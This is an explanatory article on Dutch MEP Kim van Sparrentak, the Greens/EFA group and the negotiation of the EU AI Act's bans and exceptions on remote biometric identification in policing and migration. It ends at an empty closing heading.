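# Kim van Sparrentak, the Greens/EFA group and the bans in the EU AI Act

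## Van Sparrentak's role and the law under negotiation

Kim van Sparrentak is a Dutch Green politician who negotiated the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, for the Greens/EFA group in the European Parliament. The group, an alliance of Green and regionalist parties, wanted the Act to ban remote biometric identification in public spaces, which in practice mostly means cameras with software that identifies people in a crowd by their faces. Van Sparrentak also made demands concerning welfare benefits, loans, the workplace and the power of large technology companies. The law that Parliament passed in March 2024 bans police from using live biometric identification in public, with exceptions. In the group's press release on the vote (Greens/EFA, 2024), Van Sparrentak called the law "a historic milestone", while Sergey Lagodinsky, the group's other negotiator, said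 that the protections against facial recognition "could have been more robust".

### Two negotiators for one group

Van Sparrentak entered Parliament in July 2019 for GroenLinks, the Dutch green-left party, and won a second term in 2024. From 2020 to 2022 she sat on the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in the Digital Age, a temporary body that studied the subject but could not amend legislation. She also sits on the Committee on the Internal Market and Consumer Protection (IMCO), which handles rules for products sold across the EU. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, had modelled the AI Act on product safety law, so IMCO was a natural choice to handle it. *Artificial intelligence act* (Madiega, 2021), a November briefing from Parliament's research service, already listed Van Sparrentak as the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur.

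A rapporteur is the member who steers a bill through committee, drafts the committee's report and leads Parliament's side in talks with the governments. The other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate the bill for them. Shadows table amendments, work out compromise wordings with the rapporteur, advise their own group how to vote and may join the team that negotiates with the governments. They cannot settle anything alone, because each has one vote, like any other member, and no veto.

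Shadow rapporteurs get their leverage from their group's votes. The Greens/EFA group held about a tenth of the seats at the time, and a rapporteur who needs those votes for a majority has a reason to give a Green shadow something in return. A shadow has less room to object at the end, when the deal is put to a vote as a package, because rejecting it over one article means voting against everything the group won in the others.

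Parliament, the Council (the member states' governments) and the Commission negotiate the package in closed meetings called trilogues. Biometric Update's *EU committees propose strengthened AI Act tougher on biometric surveillance* quotes European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties organisations, which called trilogues "notorious for their opacity" and considered the earlier committee stage the crucial time for influence. That opacity also makes it hard to apportion credit and blame. Outsiders can read the proposed amendments and the final law, but they depend heavily on what the negotiators chose to tell them about the talks.

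The Greens had two shadow rapporteurs because Parliament put two committees in charge. When Madiega wrote, IMCO was provisionally the only committee in charge, with the Italian Social Democrat Brando Benifei as rapporteur. By April 2022, the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022) listed both IMCO and the Committee on Civil Liberties, Justice and Home Affairs (LIBE), along with a second rapporteur, the Romanian liberal Ioan-Dragoş Tudorache. Lagodinsky, a German Green and lawyer, became the group's shadow rapporteur in LIBE. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Sergey Lagodinsky*, a profile from the German Greens' foundation, describes him and van Sparrentak as negotiating the Act together.

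It is less clear how Van Sparrentak and Lagodinsky divided the subjects, but their public statements follow a pattern. In Greens/EFA's *Breakthrough for regulating AI and banning discriminatory technologies* (2023), Van Sparrentak spoke about rules for large models such as ChatGPT and about the energy that data centres consume. Lagodinsky spoke about the bans, including the one on biometric surveillance, and about the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which certain users of AI must check its effects on people's rights before they start using it. They split the topics in much the same way after the final vote in 2024. Van Sparrentak also addressed surveillance, saying in the 2023 release that AI should not work for "surveillance states", but the group's most specific remarks on facial recognition tend to come from someone else.

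Parltrack, a website that compiles Parliament's records, lists 454 amendments to the AI Act under Van Sparrentak's name. That is a lot, even for a bill on which IMCO and LIBE had some 3,000 amendments to debate on 30 June 2022, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. Parltrack's *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 363 for Hahn, the shadow rapporteur of the liberal Renew group. Most such amendments have several signatories, and one text can count towards the total of each, so the 454 is better evidence of how much the Greens wanted to change than of how much Van Sparrentak personally drafted.

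In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, and negotiators agreed on the Omnibus in May 2026. Agence Europe's *Major digital files this year have their rapporteurs in European Parliament* again names Van Sparrentak as the Greens/EFA shadow rapporteur in IMCO, this time with the Czech member Markéta Gregorová in LIBE.

### From proposal to law

The Act took almost three years to pass, and the bans took effect nearly a year after that.

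- 21 April 2021: the Commission publishes its proposal.
- December 2022: the Council agrees its position. Police may use biometric identification in public when strictly necessary, as Biometric Update's *EU countries agree to common position on biometrics in AI Act* reported.
- 14 June 2023: Parliament adopts its position, which bans real-time identification in public spaces and most identification from recordings, according to Pingen, in *EP’s Amendments to the AI Act*. Trilogues start the same evening.
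- December 2023: the negotiators reach a deal.
- 13 March 2024: Parliament approves the final text.
- February 2025: the first bans take effect.

In June 2023, the European Parliament adopted its opening position on the AI Act rather than the final law. According to a footnote in the text adopted that day, *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), the matter went back to committee for negotiations with the other institutions. The Council had taken a different position on policing six months earlier.

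### Four levels of risk

The Act sorts AI mainly by use, so the same face-matching software can be legal in one setting and illegal in another. Madiega describes four risk levels in the proposal, and the finished law keeps them.

The Act bans uses of AI in its highest risk category, those that pose an unacceptable risk. The proposal named four such practices, including social scoring by public authorities. The European Commission's current guide to the law, *AI Act*, lists nine. Eight of those bans have applied since February 2025. The AI Omnibus added the ninth, which takes effect in December 2026 and covers AI that generates non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material.

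High-risk systems, the category below the banned ones, may be sold and used if set duties are met. The proposal required providers to manage risks, test their systems, control data quality and make human oversight possible. Most providers of stand-alone systems could certify their own compliance. The exception was biometric identification, which an outside body had to assess. The high-risk areas included policing, migration and border control, and access to public benefits.

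A limited-risk system, such as a chatbot, brings only duties of transparency. Everything else, which is most AI, carries no new obligations.

The distinction between the top two levels mattered most to the Greens. Under a ban, police may not use a system at all, whereas under a high-risk classification they may use it after they and their supplier meet certain requirements. Both are forms of regulation, so a politician can truthfully say of either that the law now "covers" facial recognition.

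### The Dutch child benefits scandal

The Dutch childcare benefits scandal, Van Sparrentak's best-known example of what the law should prevent, belongs at the high-risk level. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority, which also pays out childcare allowances, wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It often demanded years of payments back over small paperwork errors, and many families fell deep into debt. A self-learning risk model helped select which claims officials examined, partly based on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, three months before the Commission published its proposal. According to *Zeven aandachtspunten voor de AI-verordening*, a Dutch briefing on the AI Act, the scandal brought the country's debate about opaque and discriminatory AI decisions to a head.

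After the final vote in 2024, Van Sparrentak said that people in Europe would "never again stand empty handed against a computer", as they had in that scandal. In Greens/EFA's *Commission proposal on AI good first step* (2021), Van Sparrentak had already warned that systems for ranking people in social security, lending and health insurance were prone to error and discrimination, and had asked for certification of every high-risk application, with human oversight.

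"Never again" promises more than an AI law can deliver on its own. The model only flagged claims. Officials then made the accusations, under a harsh reading of the benefit rules that the courts upheld for years. An AI law can regulate the model and require somebody to supervise it, but it does not change the benefit rules. The scandal makes a good case for strict duties on automated welfare decisions. Because it involved no cameras, it supports a ban on facial recognition only indirectly, through the shared worry that a system will make mistakes and that they will fall hardest on minorities.

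### What remote biometric identification means

Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, without their active involvement, by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. The European Commission's draft law, published with its *Explanatory Memorandum*, added the condition that the user of the system does not know in advance whether the person will be there.

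Unlocking a phone with one's face is different, although the underlying technology may be similar. The owner holds up the phone on purpose, and the phone compares one face with one stored template to check whether it is the owner's. Specialists call this verification. By contrast, a camera above the entrance to a railway station, connected to a police list of 2,000 wanted people, would compare every passer-by with every face on the list. The commuters have not asked for this and may not know it is happening, and nearly all of them are of no interest to the police.

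Some members wanted the text to spell out the difference. Parltrack's *93 Amendments of Adam BIELAN related to 2021/0106(COD)* includes a proposal by Bielan, a Polish conservative, to exclude systems that only confirm someone's identity for access to a service, a device or a building. The recitals of the final Act, the explanatory passages before its articles, contain a similar exclusion that mentions unlocking a device.

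The Act also distinguishes between real-time and retrospective identification. Identification is real-time if the station camera alerts police while the wanted person is still walking to the platform. It is retrospective, or "post" identification in the Act's wording, if officers run the faces in last week's recording against the database. The Commission's definition of real-time also covered short delays, so that police could not escape the rule by briefly holding back the images, but the definition did not specify how long a short delay could be.

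Campaigners and the Greens prefer the phrase "biometric mass surveillance" for untargeted biometric monitoring of public spaces. The Act does not define the phrase, so people who agree on what the Act says can still disagree about whether it bans biometric mass surveillance.

### The Commission's proposal of April 2021

The Commission proposed to ban police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, unless the use was strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

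1. a targeted search for specific potential victims of crime, including missing children;
2. the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a terrorist attack;
3. the detection, localisation, identification or prosecution of a suspect or perpetrator of a serious offence.

The third exception was probably the widest. An offence counted as "serious" if it was on the list that EU countries use for the European arrest warrant and carried a maximum sentence of at least three years in the country concerned. The list's 32 categories include terrorism and human trafficking, but also fraud, forgery and computer crime. Because national law set the sentence, the reach of the exception could vary between countries.

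The exceptions came with safeguards. Police would have to weigh the harm they expected if they did not use the system against the consequences for the rights of everyone concerned. They would also have to limit when and where they used it and whom they looked for. Madiega adds that a member state would first have to choose to allow such uses, and police would need authorisation from a judge or an administrative authority.

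The ban was also narrow even without its exceptions. It applied only to law enforcement, so facial recognition at borders, in markets, on public transport and even in schools could go ahead, Madiega notes, if the system passed its conformity assessment. It applied only to real-time identification, so police could still search recordings under the high-risk rules. It also covered only use, so companies could still build and sell these systems, although the draft prohibited sale as well as use for the other three banned practices. The Commission also exempted AI components of the EU's large databases for borders, migration and security if they were in service before the law had applied for a year, unless later changes to the legislation behind those databases significantly altered the systems' design or purpose.

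On the day, Van Sparrentak called the proposal "an essential first step" that "lacks bite in crucial places". In her statement she also discussed enforcement and people's ability to complain to the authorities, but did not mention facial recognition. In the same release, Patrick Breyer, a German Pirate Party member who sat with the group, called the procedural requirements for using facial recognition "a mere smokescreen" and said the proposal would bring the technology to public spaces across the EU.

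## The case for a full ban on remote biometric identification

Van Sparrentak's statement on the Commission's proposal did not mention facial recognition. Fourteen months later, in June 2022, she and Lagodinsky proposed banning remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, with no exceptions for anyone.

### What the Greens proposed in June 2022

The Greens' main amendment, number 1242, appears in Parltrack's *Activities of Sergey LAGODINSKY related to 2021/0106(COD)*. They deleted the word "real-time", so the ban would also cover searches of recordings. They also deleted "for the purpose of law enforcement", which extended the ban beyond the police to every other user, such as a town council or a supermarket. They further extended it to developing and selling the systems, and to online spaces as well as physical ones. Three more amendments deleted the Commission's exceptions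 for finding victims such as missing children, preventing attacks and pursuing suspects of serious crimes.

With no permitted uses left, the safeguards had no purpose, and Lagodinsky's file also contains deletions of these safeguards, which were the weighing of harms, prior authorisation and each country's choice whether to allow live identification.

The European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023), which names the signatories, puts Van Sparrentak first on the main ban and on all three deletions of exceptions. Lagodinsky and two other Greens, Alexandra Geese and Alviina Alametsä, signed with her. She was also the first signatory of proposals to ban:

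- emotion recognition, except as an assistive technology for a person's own use;
- biometric categorisation, which means sorting people by traits such as sex, age, ethnicity or political orientation on the basis of their bodies;
- predictive policing, whether the prediction concerns a person, a group or a place;
- face databases built by scraping social media or camera footage, and police use of private face databases;
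- remote biometric identification in migration management, border surveillance and humanitarian aid.

The ban on categorisation had no exceptions, so as worded, it would have covered a camera that estimates whether a customer is old enough to buy alcohol.

In one of their smaller amendments, the Greens redefined "real-time" identification as identification on a continuous or large-scale basis, "without limitation to a particular past incident". This would have changed little in their main ban, which no longer used the term. But it suggests that they saw a difference between scanning everybody and investigating one crime, and Parliament's eventual compromise was based on much the same distinction.

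### The argument against any exception

Pieced together from statements by the Greens and allied campaigners, the case for a full ban runs roughly like this:

1. People who know that cameras can identify them are less willing to take part in lawful protests and meetings.
2. The systems make mistakes, and the mistakes fall more often on minorities.
3. Police can use an exception only if the cameras, software and databases are already in place.
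4. Authorisation by a judge controls individual searches, but it does not stop lawmakers from widening the permitted uses later.

If all four hold, an exception for a good cause creates the very system that the ban was supposed to prevent.

Most people in a protest crowd are visible to the police but anonymous in practice. AlgorithmWatch's *Members of the European Parliament could protect us from biometric surveillance*, an open letter from campaign groups, warned that remote identification destroys that anonymity. Another letter, in Statewatch's *MEPs called upon to ban biometric mass surveillance*, listed football fans, schoolchildren, and visitors to LGBTQ+ bars and places of worship among those already under such surveillance. EU lawmakers acknowledged in *Recital 32* of the final Act that live identification can "evoke a feeling of constant surveillance" and discourage people from assembling.

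Lawmakers have acknowledged that surveillance can deter people from protesting, but nobody can put a reliable figure on the effect. In March 2025 Hungary banned Pride marches and allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who went anyway. That June, well over 100,000 people are thought to have marched in Budapest, more than ever before, so surveillance does not always prevent large protests. But the turnout doesn't show who stayed at home, and a teacher in a small town may have had more to fear from being identified than a student in the capital. The deterrent effect is plausible, and probably strongest for people with something to lose.

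The evidence on errors is better. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face-matching algorithms and found that many produced false matches far more often for Black and Asian faces than for white ones. Some of the most accurate algorithms showed hardly any gap.

Even small error rates matter when a camera scans everyone. Suppose 100,000 people pass a station camera in a day, ten of them are on the wanted list, and the software recognises nine of those ten. Suppose it also wrongly matches 0.1% of the 90,000 passengers from the majority and 0.5% of the 10,000 from a minority. Police then receive nine correct alerts and 140 false ones. The minority makes up a tenth of the passengers but more than a third of the false alerts. These numbers are invented, but they show how the Greens/EFA group could complain of "large numbers of innocent citizens" wrongly reported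 by systems whose error rates seem tiny.

Errors and bias are good reasons for strict rules, but the case for a permanent ban has to rest on something else. Better software could solve both problems, and a lawmaker could demand a minimum accuracy for every group instead of a ban. Birgit Sippel, a German Social Democrat who also wanted a ban, said that even systems without any errors would be unacceptable. She was speaking at a meeting with campaigners described in Patrick Breyer's *EU lawmakers and civil society call on Member States*.

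The case for a full ban depends more on the claim about infrastructure. A city that wants to be able to use remote identification to find a missing child has to buy the software, connect the cameras and train the staff in advance, and then it has a working system all year round. In *Biometric and behavioural mass surveillance in EU Member states*, a study commissioned by the Greens/EFA group, Ragazzi, Kuskonmaz and colleagues (2021) reported that public and private bodies were increasingly deploying "smart surveillance" that included remote identification. They warned that it could become biometric mass surveillance if left unchecked, which is more cautious than the campaigners' claim that it already had.

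The premise is a bit too strong. Police can bring cameras in a van for one afternoon and then drive them away, as they do in London. Much of the infrastructure also exists regardless of the AI Act, because cities already have cameras and police already have photographs. A ban on identification would leave both in place but keep out the software that connects them.

A judge can refuse a search that the law does not allow, but cannot stop lawmakers from later allowing more. Under the Commission's draft, police could also start an urgent search before asking for authorisation. Hungary is the clearest example of expansion, because the offence there, marching in a banned parade, is punishable by a fine and far less serious than terrorism. Belgium is a milder example. According to the campaigners' letter, its parliament was considering a moratorium on biometric surveillance in 2022. By December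 2024, a bill before the Belgian Chamber of Representatives (2024) proposed to authorise live identification by police under the strict conditions of the AI Act. The bill was only a proposal and stayed within the exceptions, so it is evidence of interest in using the exceptions rather than of their expansion.

A full ban is harder to erode than a ban with exceptions. Lawmakers can repeal a ban just as they can widen an exception, but repealing an EU-wide ban takes a majority in the European Parliament and among the governments, while a single national parliament can decide to use an exception that EU law already contains.

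### Missing children, terrorist attacks and serious crime

The centre-right European People's Party (EPP), the largest group in Parliament, led the opposition there to a full ban. A speaker in the June 2023 plenary debate complained that groups on the left and even in the centre refused to use AI "to protect children, catch criminals and protect us from terrorism", according to Agence Europe's *On eve of European Parliament vote on 'AI Act'*. Most governments also wanted police to have access to the technology. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commission's executive vice-president, similarly supported strict limits on live use with exceptions for cases such as terrorism or missing children, in an interview quoted in Biometric Update's *EU Parliament approves AI Act amid heated biometrics debates*.

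If a six-year-old disappeared at a railway station, the Greens' amendment would bar the police from using facial recognition to search for the child, even if they had a recent photograph and the parents' consent. The software would compare each passer-by filmed by the existing cameras with that photograph and discard any face that didn't match, so it would identify only the child. A judge could limit the search to one station and three hours. Officers may already stand at the exits with the same photograph and look at every face, and the software would do this faster and without getting tired.

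The same reasoning applies to a bomber whose face is known after a first attack and who may be planning a second. Human rights law usually weighs one right against another and gives great weight to the right to life. An absolute ban decides in advance in favour of privacy and assembly, even when the intrusion is small and the danger is great.

Breyer gave most of the group's sharper replies. On the eve of the vote, he accused supporters of biometric surveillance of wanting to hand authoritarian governments "an unprecedented weapon of oppression". When the Greens presented the study by Ragazzi and colleagues in 2021, Agence Europe quoted him as saying that it also showed many of these technologies to be ineffective against crime. The two replies seem to conflict, since a tool that fails to find criminals should also be a poor weapon against dissidents. They can both be true if the harm comes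 mainly from the deterrent effect of people believing they are being watched.

Reclaim Your Face's *Parliament calls loud and clear for a ban on biometric mass surveillance* gives a better reply to the case of the missing child. The campaign, a coalition of civil society groups, called the exceptions a "blueprint" for mass surveillance. A station that can search for one child can search for everyone who attended a demonstration by changing the list of people it looks for. Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur, said that nobody should take democracy for granted in the EU, where some governments were already working against democratic principles.

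The disagreement is mainly about who will control the list in ten years' time, and less about the child. Someone who trusts courts and future governments has good reason to accept a narrow exception, while someone who does not will accept an occasional failed search to avoid having the system. The Greens took the second view. They never really showed that failed searches would do little harm, and the claim that the technology does not work is a weak substitute, because it may work well next year.

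The full ban was hardest to defend for recorded footage. If a camera films a murder, comparing the killer's face with a police database looks a lot like ordinary detective work. Campaigners answered that police could use the same method months later to identify journalists' sources or people seeking reproductive healthcare. That is a good reason to forbid open-ended searches, but it is less clear why police should be barred from searching for the murderer.

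### The undertaking of November 2022

Parliament had already called for a ban in October 2021, in a non-binding resolution passed by 377 votes to 248, as reported in Common Dreams' *'Historic Moment': EU Approves Call for Sweeping Ban on Facial Recognition Surveillance* (2021). Ten of the amendments that members tabled to the AI Act deleted the exception for missing children in identical terms. Their signatories ranged from The Left to Jorge Buxadé of the Spanish far-right party Vox.

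Reclaim Your Face counted 177 members behind a stronger ban. That figure is generous because it counts 24 signatories of a full ban as 158 members, on the grounds that some of them spoke for whole groups. Another 18 wanted to ban only live identification. Three EPP members wanted to regulate the technology as high-risk instead of banning it. Biometric Update's *EU parliament majority now in favor of banning AI surveillance in public* reported that the liberal Renew group came out in favour of a ban in September 2022, and described this as a U-turn by the group's co-rapporteur, Tudorache.

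On 8 November 2022, ten members from four groups hosted a meeting with campaigners in Parliament. Greens/EFA's *Stopping Biometric Mass Surveillance in Europe* (2022) gives the date and lists Van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and Breyer among the hosts. According to Breyer, the meeting ended with "several commitments not to agree to an AI Act trilogue agreement" that lacked "a ban on BMS" (biometric mass surveillance).

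Breyer does not name the members who made these commitments. He lists Van Sparrentak as the second member to speak and writes that all the speakers agreed on the need for a strict ban, but he does not quote her. None of the members he quotes makes the promise explicitly. Benifei, the other co-rapporteur, comes closest by promising to do his best to get a complete ban in Parliament's own position. Silicon Republic's *EU lawmakers are calling for a full ban on biometric surveillance* (2022) went further, reporting that "the MEPs" and 76 organisations had agreed not to support an Act without a ban. That would include Van Sparrentak, but it reads like a loose paraphrase of "several commitments". It is fair to say that she co-hosted and spoke at a meeting where negotiators made this commitment, but there is no good evidence that she made it herself.

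Because the term has no legal definition, the wording also let negotiators accept a ban with exceptions and say they had kept their word.

### Parliament's position of June 2023

The two committees voted on 11 May 2023. In the draft voting list, remote biometric identification had its own compromise amendment, so members could reject that ban and still support the others. The compromise passed by 57 votes to 36, with 10 abstentions, according to Breyer's press release on the vote. Under the voting list, the Greens' own amendments on the point lapsed once the compromise was adopted.

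Before the plenary vote, the EPP again proposed exceptions to the ban on live facial recognition, for cases such as terrorist attacks and missing people, but lost. On 14 June Parliament adopted its position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. That vote was on the whole text, so the committee result is a better guide to how divided Parliament was on facial recognition.

| | Greens' amendments, June 2022 | Parliament's position, June 2023 |
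|---|---|---|
| Live identification in public | Full ban | Full ban on use |
| Identification from recordings | Full ban | Ban, except for police searches connected to a specific serious crime, with prior judicial authorisation |
| Private users | Same ban as for police | Same ban on live use as for police |
| Developing and selling the systems | Ban | No ban |
| Emotion recognition | Ban, except for personal assistive use | Ban in policing, border management, workplaces and education |
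| Biometric categorisation | Full ban | Ban on categorisation by sensitive characteristics |

The Greens had won everything they wanted on live identification and most of what they wanted on recordings. Police would need a judge's approval before searching a recording, and the search would have to be targeted and concern a crime that had already happened. They could look for a murderer, for example, but not trawl through a month of station footage. Verdict had already reported that the committees' version included an exception for prosecuting serious crimes.

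Lagodinsky called the new bans "a big win for our group" and the overall compromise a reasonable balance. In Social Europe's *European Parliament on AI Act* (2023), Sarah Chander and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi were nearly as pleased but objected that Parliament had added no bans on discriminatory profiling of migrants or on AI that helps with illegal pushbacks at the border.

The governments still had to agree. Biometric Update's *EU considers some remote biometric identification in a trade-off for prohibitions* reported that by November 2023, Parliament was seriously considering allowing police limited use of live biometric identification in exchange for concessions elsewhere.

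## What the December 2023 deal allowed in policing and migration

The last trilogue began on 6 December 2023, and the negotiators announced a deal on 8 December. Parliament gave up its full ban on live identification and accepted a ban with exceptions for the police. It had less to give up on migration, because its own position banned few uses of AI by border and asylum authorities.

### What the governments demanded

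The German news site netzpolitik.org obtained the text that the Council proposed during the trilogue, and Henning, in *The Member States’ Wish List*, published it in full. The governments wanted:

- live identification for three purposes, including the pursuit of suspects in 19 kinds of crime;
- searches of recorded footage under the high-risk rules, with a duty to notify the authorities but no need for a judge's approval;
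- a ban on emotion recognition at work and in education only;
- permission to sort people by race, religion or political opinion, using their biometric data, if the trait had a direct link to a specific crime or threat.

Some governments wanted the deal to allow more. Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025), in *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, analysed more than 100 documents from meetings of the governments' ambassadors. In late November 2023, France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries pushed for a longer list of crimes, while Greece demanded that the ban explicitly exclude prisons and border zones. France also wanted to be able to search for people by a badge or accessory that expressed a belief, if they were involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk.

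Parliament's side was divided. Tudorache, one of its two rapporteurs, seems to have supported the Council's demands for a time, according to press reports that Henning cites. Benifei, the other rapporteur, opposed them. Parliament's negotiators eventually agreed on a list of counter-demands with more bans. An official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the talks reached the bans only at six in the morning, after negotiating all night.

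Comparing the leaked text with the final Act gives a fair idea of what each side won, though not of which concessions were exchanged for which. The Council got its exceptions for live identification and its narrow ban on emotion recognition. Parliament got computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods removed from the list of crimes, and cut the time police have to request authorisation in an emergency from 48 hours to 24. In a few places the final Act is looser than the Council's own text. For example, the leaked version required a judge's authorisation, whereas the Act also accepts authorisation from an independent administrative authority.

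Parliament also kept a ban on inferring people's race, beliefs or sexual orientation from their biometric data, but with a badly worded exemption for law enforcement. Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police remain free to use such systems. The exemption seems narrower in the Act's recitals, where the example is sorting images by hair or eye colour.

### Live identification by police

Article 5 of the Act, in the text of the Council of the EU (2024), bans police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

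1. a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons;
2. the prevention of a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or of a genuine threat of a terrorist attack that is present or foreseeable;
3. the localisation or identification of a suspect in one of 16 listed kinds of crime, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years in the country concerned.

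The four-year threshold refers to the maximum sentence the law allows, which may be far longer than the suspect would get. It is still stricter than the Commission's proposal, which had a threshold of three years and twice as many categories of crime. The list no longer includes fraud and forgery, but it does include murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery, as well as two vaguer entries, sabotage and environmental crime. If a country treats damage to a pipeline as sabotage and punishes it with up to five years in prison, its police could ask to use live cameras to look for a climate activist.

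Under Article 5, police can use live identification only if their country has passed a law permitting it, and each country may permit it for all three purposes, some of them or none. The police must then complete a fundamental rights impact assessment, register the system and obtain authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. The judge or authority must be satisfied that the search is necessary and proportionate and covers no more time, territory or people than it has to.

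In an emergency, police may start without authorisation or registration, but they must request authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data and results. They must still complete the impact assessment beforehand, which the Council's leaked text would have let them postpone. They may not take a decision that harms someone legally, such as an arrest, based solely on a software match.

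Police may use the system only to confirm the identity of a person they are specifically looking for, so they may not use it to identify whoever happens to be there. The system still scans everyone else in the crowd when police use it to look for that person.

The ban no longer covers private users, although Parliament had wanted it to. A supermarket that scans its customers' faces falls under data protection law, which generally prohibits this with limited exceptions. The Act also does not apply to AI that authorities use exclusively for national security. The recitals bring a system back under the Act when anyone uses it for law enforcement or public security, so Maggiore and colleagues overstate the exemption when they warn that police could freely monitor a climate demonstration by citing national security. But the demonstrators may never find out which purpose the police had, and so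 may have no way to challenge it.

### Recorded footage and the dispute of January 2024

The rules on recordings are much looser. Article 26 of the Act, as published on the European Commission's help site, requires police who search footage for a suspect or a convicted person to get authorisation from a judge, or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. They can ask for it up to 48 hours after they start and don't have to show that the case was urgent.

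Police need no authorisation to search a recording for the "initial identification of a potential suspect", if they base it on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This is probably the most common reason for such a search, as when a camera films a crime and nobody knows who the person is.

Article 26 forbids untargeted searches that have no link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. It does not require the crime to be serious, so on the face of it shoplifting would be enough. Recital 95, which the German data protection consultancy DATUREX reproduces, adds that searches of recordings should not lead to indiscriminate surveillance or be used to get around the ban on live identification.

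In January 2024 Svenja Hahn, the liberal shadow rapporteur, objected that the negotiators had not agreed to this. According to Biometric Update's *EU lawmaker*, she said the Council's draft of 22 December had added a way for police to search recordings without court approval, and called the text an "attack on civil rights". Breyer made a similar complaint in *AI Act threatens to make facial surveillance commonplace in Europe*.

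The evidence mostly supports Hahn. The European Parliament's press release on the deal said that police would search recordings "strictly" for people convicted or suspected of a serious crime, and that the exceptions would need prior judicial authorisation. In Parliament's March 2024 summary of the law, the crime no longer had to be serious. In the drafters' defence, the negotiators had settled principles in December and left much of the wording for later, and nobody had yet defined "serious". But the word was removed instead of defined, and Parliament approved the law in March without restoring either condition.

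### Migration and border control

Parliament's June 2023 position already lacked the bans on profiling and pushbacks that campaigners had sought, and the Greens' proposed ban on remote biometric identification in migration and border surveillance. It included a ban on emotion recognition in border management, but Parliament's negotiators gave that up in December.

A border guard may therefore use software that supposedly detects lies or fear in a traveller's face, although an employer may not use it on staff. The EU had already funded a trial of similar software in the iBorderCtrl project, where an animated border guard questioned travellers while the software looked for signs of deception in their faces.

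The Council of the EU's text makes four uses of AI in migration high-risk rather than banning them: lie detectors and similar tools; assessments of the risk a traveller poses, including the risk of irregular migration; help with deciding applications for asylum, visas and residence permits; and systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for checks of travel documents. The leaked document marks the last of these as based on Parliament's proposal.

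The ban on live identification barely applies at the border, because a recital excludes "prisons or border control" from publicly accessible spaces. heise online's *AI Regulation* had already reported this exclusion as part of the governments' earlier position in the Council. Article 3, which defines publicly accessible spaces, contains no such exclusion, and recitals can guide the interpretation of a law's articles but cannot override them. A court could therefore read the exclusion narrowly and apply it to an airport's passport desks but not its departure hall. Another recital lets police, border and asylum authorities identify someone during an identity check without prior authorisation under the Act, if the person refuses or is unable to prove who they are.

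Migration authorities also have lighter duties than other users of high-risk systems. Two people must normally verify a biometric match before anyone acts on it, but EU or national law can exempt police and border guards if lawmakers consider the check disproportionate. Police and border guards also register their systems in a non-public section of the EU database. This means a journalist could not look up which AI a border force uses to assess asylum seekers, as they could for the AI a welfare office uses to assess claims.

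AI components of the EU's large databases have the latest deadline for complying with the Act's high-risk rules. These databases include the Schengen Information System, which holds police and border alerts, and Eurodac, which holds the fingerprints of asylum seekers. Components in service before August 2027 have until 31 December 2030 to comply. This is stricter than the Commission's proposal, which contained a largely open-ended exemption. The Act's bans apply to these components without the delay.

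Erik Marquardt, a German Green member of Parliament who works on migration, made the most specific Green criticism of these rules. In *The world's first AI law*, he wrote that the Greens had not succeeded in regulating live monitoring at the borders. He warned that profiling, automated risk assessments and pervasive surveillance could violate the rights of asylum seekers, and that the Act would do little to prevent this. He also wrote that there was a lack of reliable data on how often such systems make mistakes. He is only partly right about facial recognition, because the 2019 tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology included photographs from border crossings. Much less is known about how the systems perform in daily use by European border guards.

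Marquardt nevertheless wrote that the group was satisfied with the outcome. He listed the lack of a ban on biometric surveillance among the group's concessions and the ban on real-time identification among its successes. Both descriptions are defensible because the ban has exceptions.

### One robbery under three versions of the law

Suppose a man robs a jeweller at gunpoint and the shop's camera films his face. In his country, armed robbery carries up to ten years in prison and a national law allows live identification in such cases. The table shows whether the authorities could use remote biometric identification to look for him.

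| | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police use live cameras at a station | Yes, with authorisation | No | Yes, with authorisation, an impact assessment and registration |
| Police search recorded station footage | Yes, under high-risk rules | Only for certain crimes, with a judge's prior approval | Yes, under high-risk rules; authorisation within 48 hours, except to identify an unknown suspect |
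| Border guards use live cameras at a crossing | Yes, with authorisation if the crossing counts as a public space | No, if the crossing counts as a public space | Yes, under high-risk rules; no authorisation under the Act |

Parliament's rule on recordings was stricter than it looks because it defined serious crime by reference to Article 83(1) of the EU's main treaty. That article's list includes terrorism, human trafficking and organised crime, but not robbery or murder as such. Police could probably have searched for the robber if he belonged to a gang, but not if he acted alone. The same would have applied to most murderers. Few voters would have found this distinction easy to understand, and it gave the governments a good argument against Parliament's text.

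Under the final Act, police need no authorisation to compare the face from the shop with their own database, because they don't yet know who the man is. If the comparison identifies him and they then search a week of recorded station footage to trace his movements, they are looking for a known suspect and must request authorisation within 48 hours.

The Act does not require border guards to ask a judge before searching for a man's face among everyone in the passport queue, though national law and data protection law still apply and may well require more. If he walks past the desks into the station behind them, he is in a public space, where the police need authorisation for the same search.

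### Did the Act legalise facial recognition?

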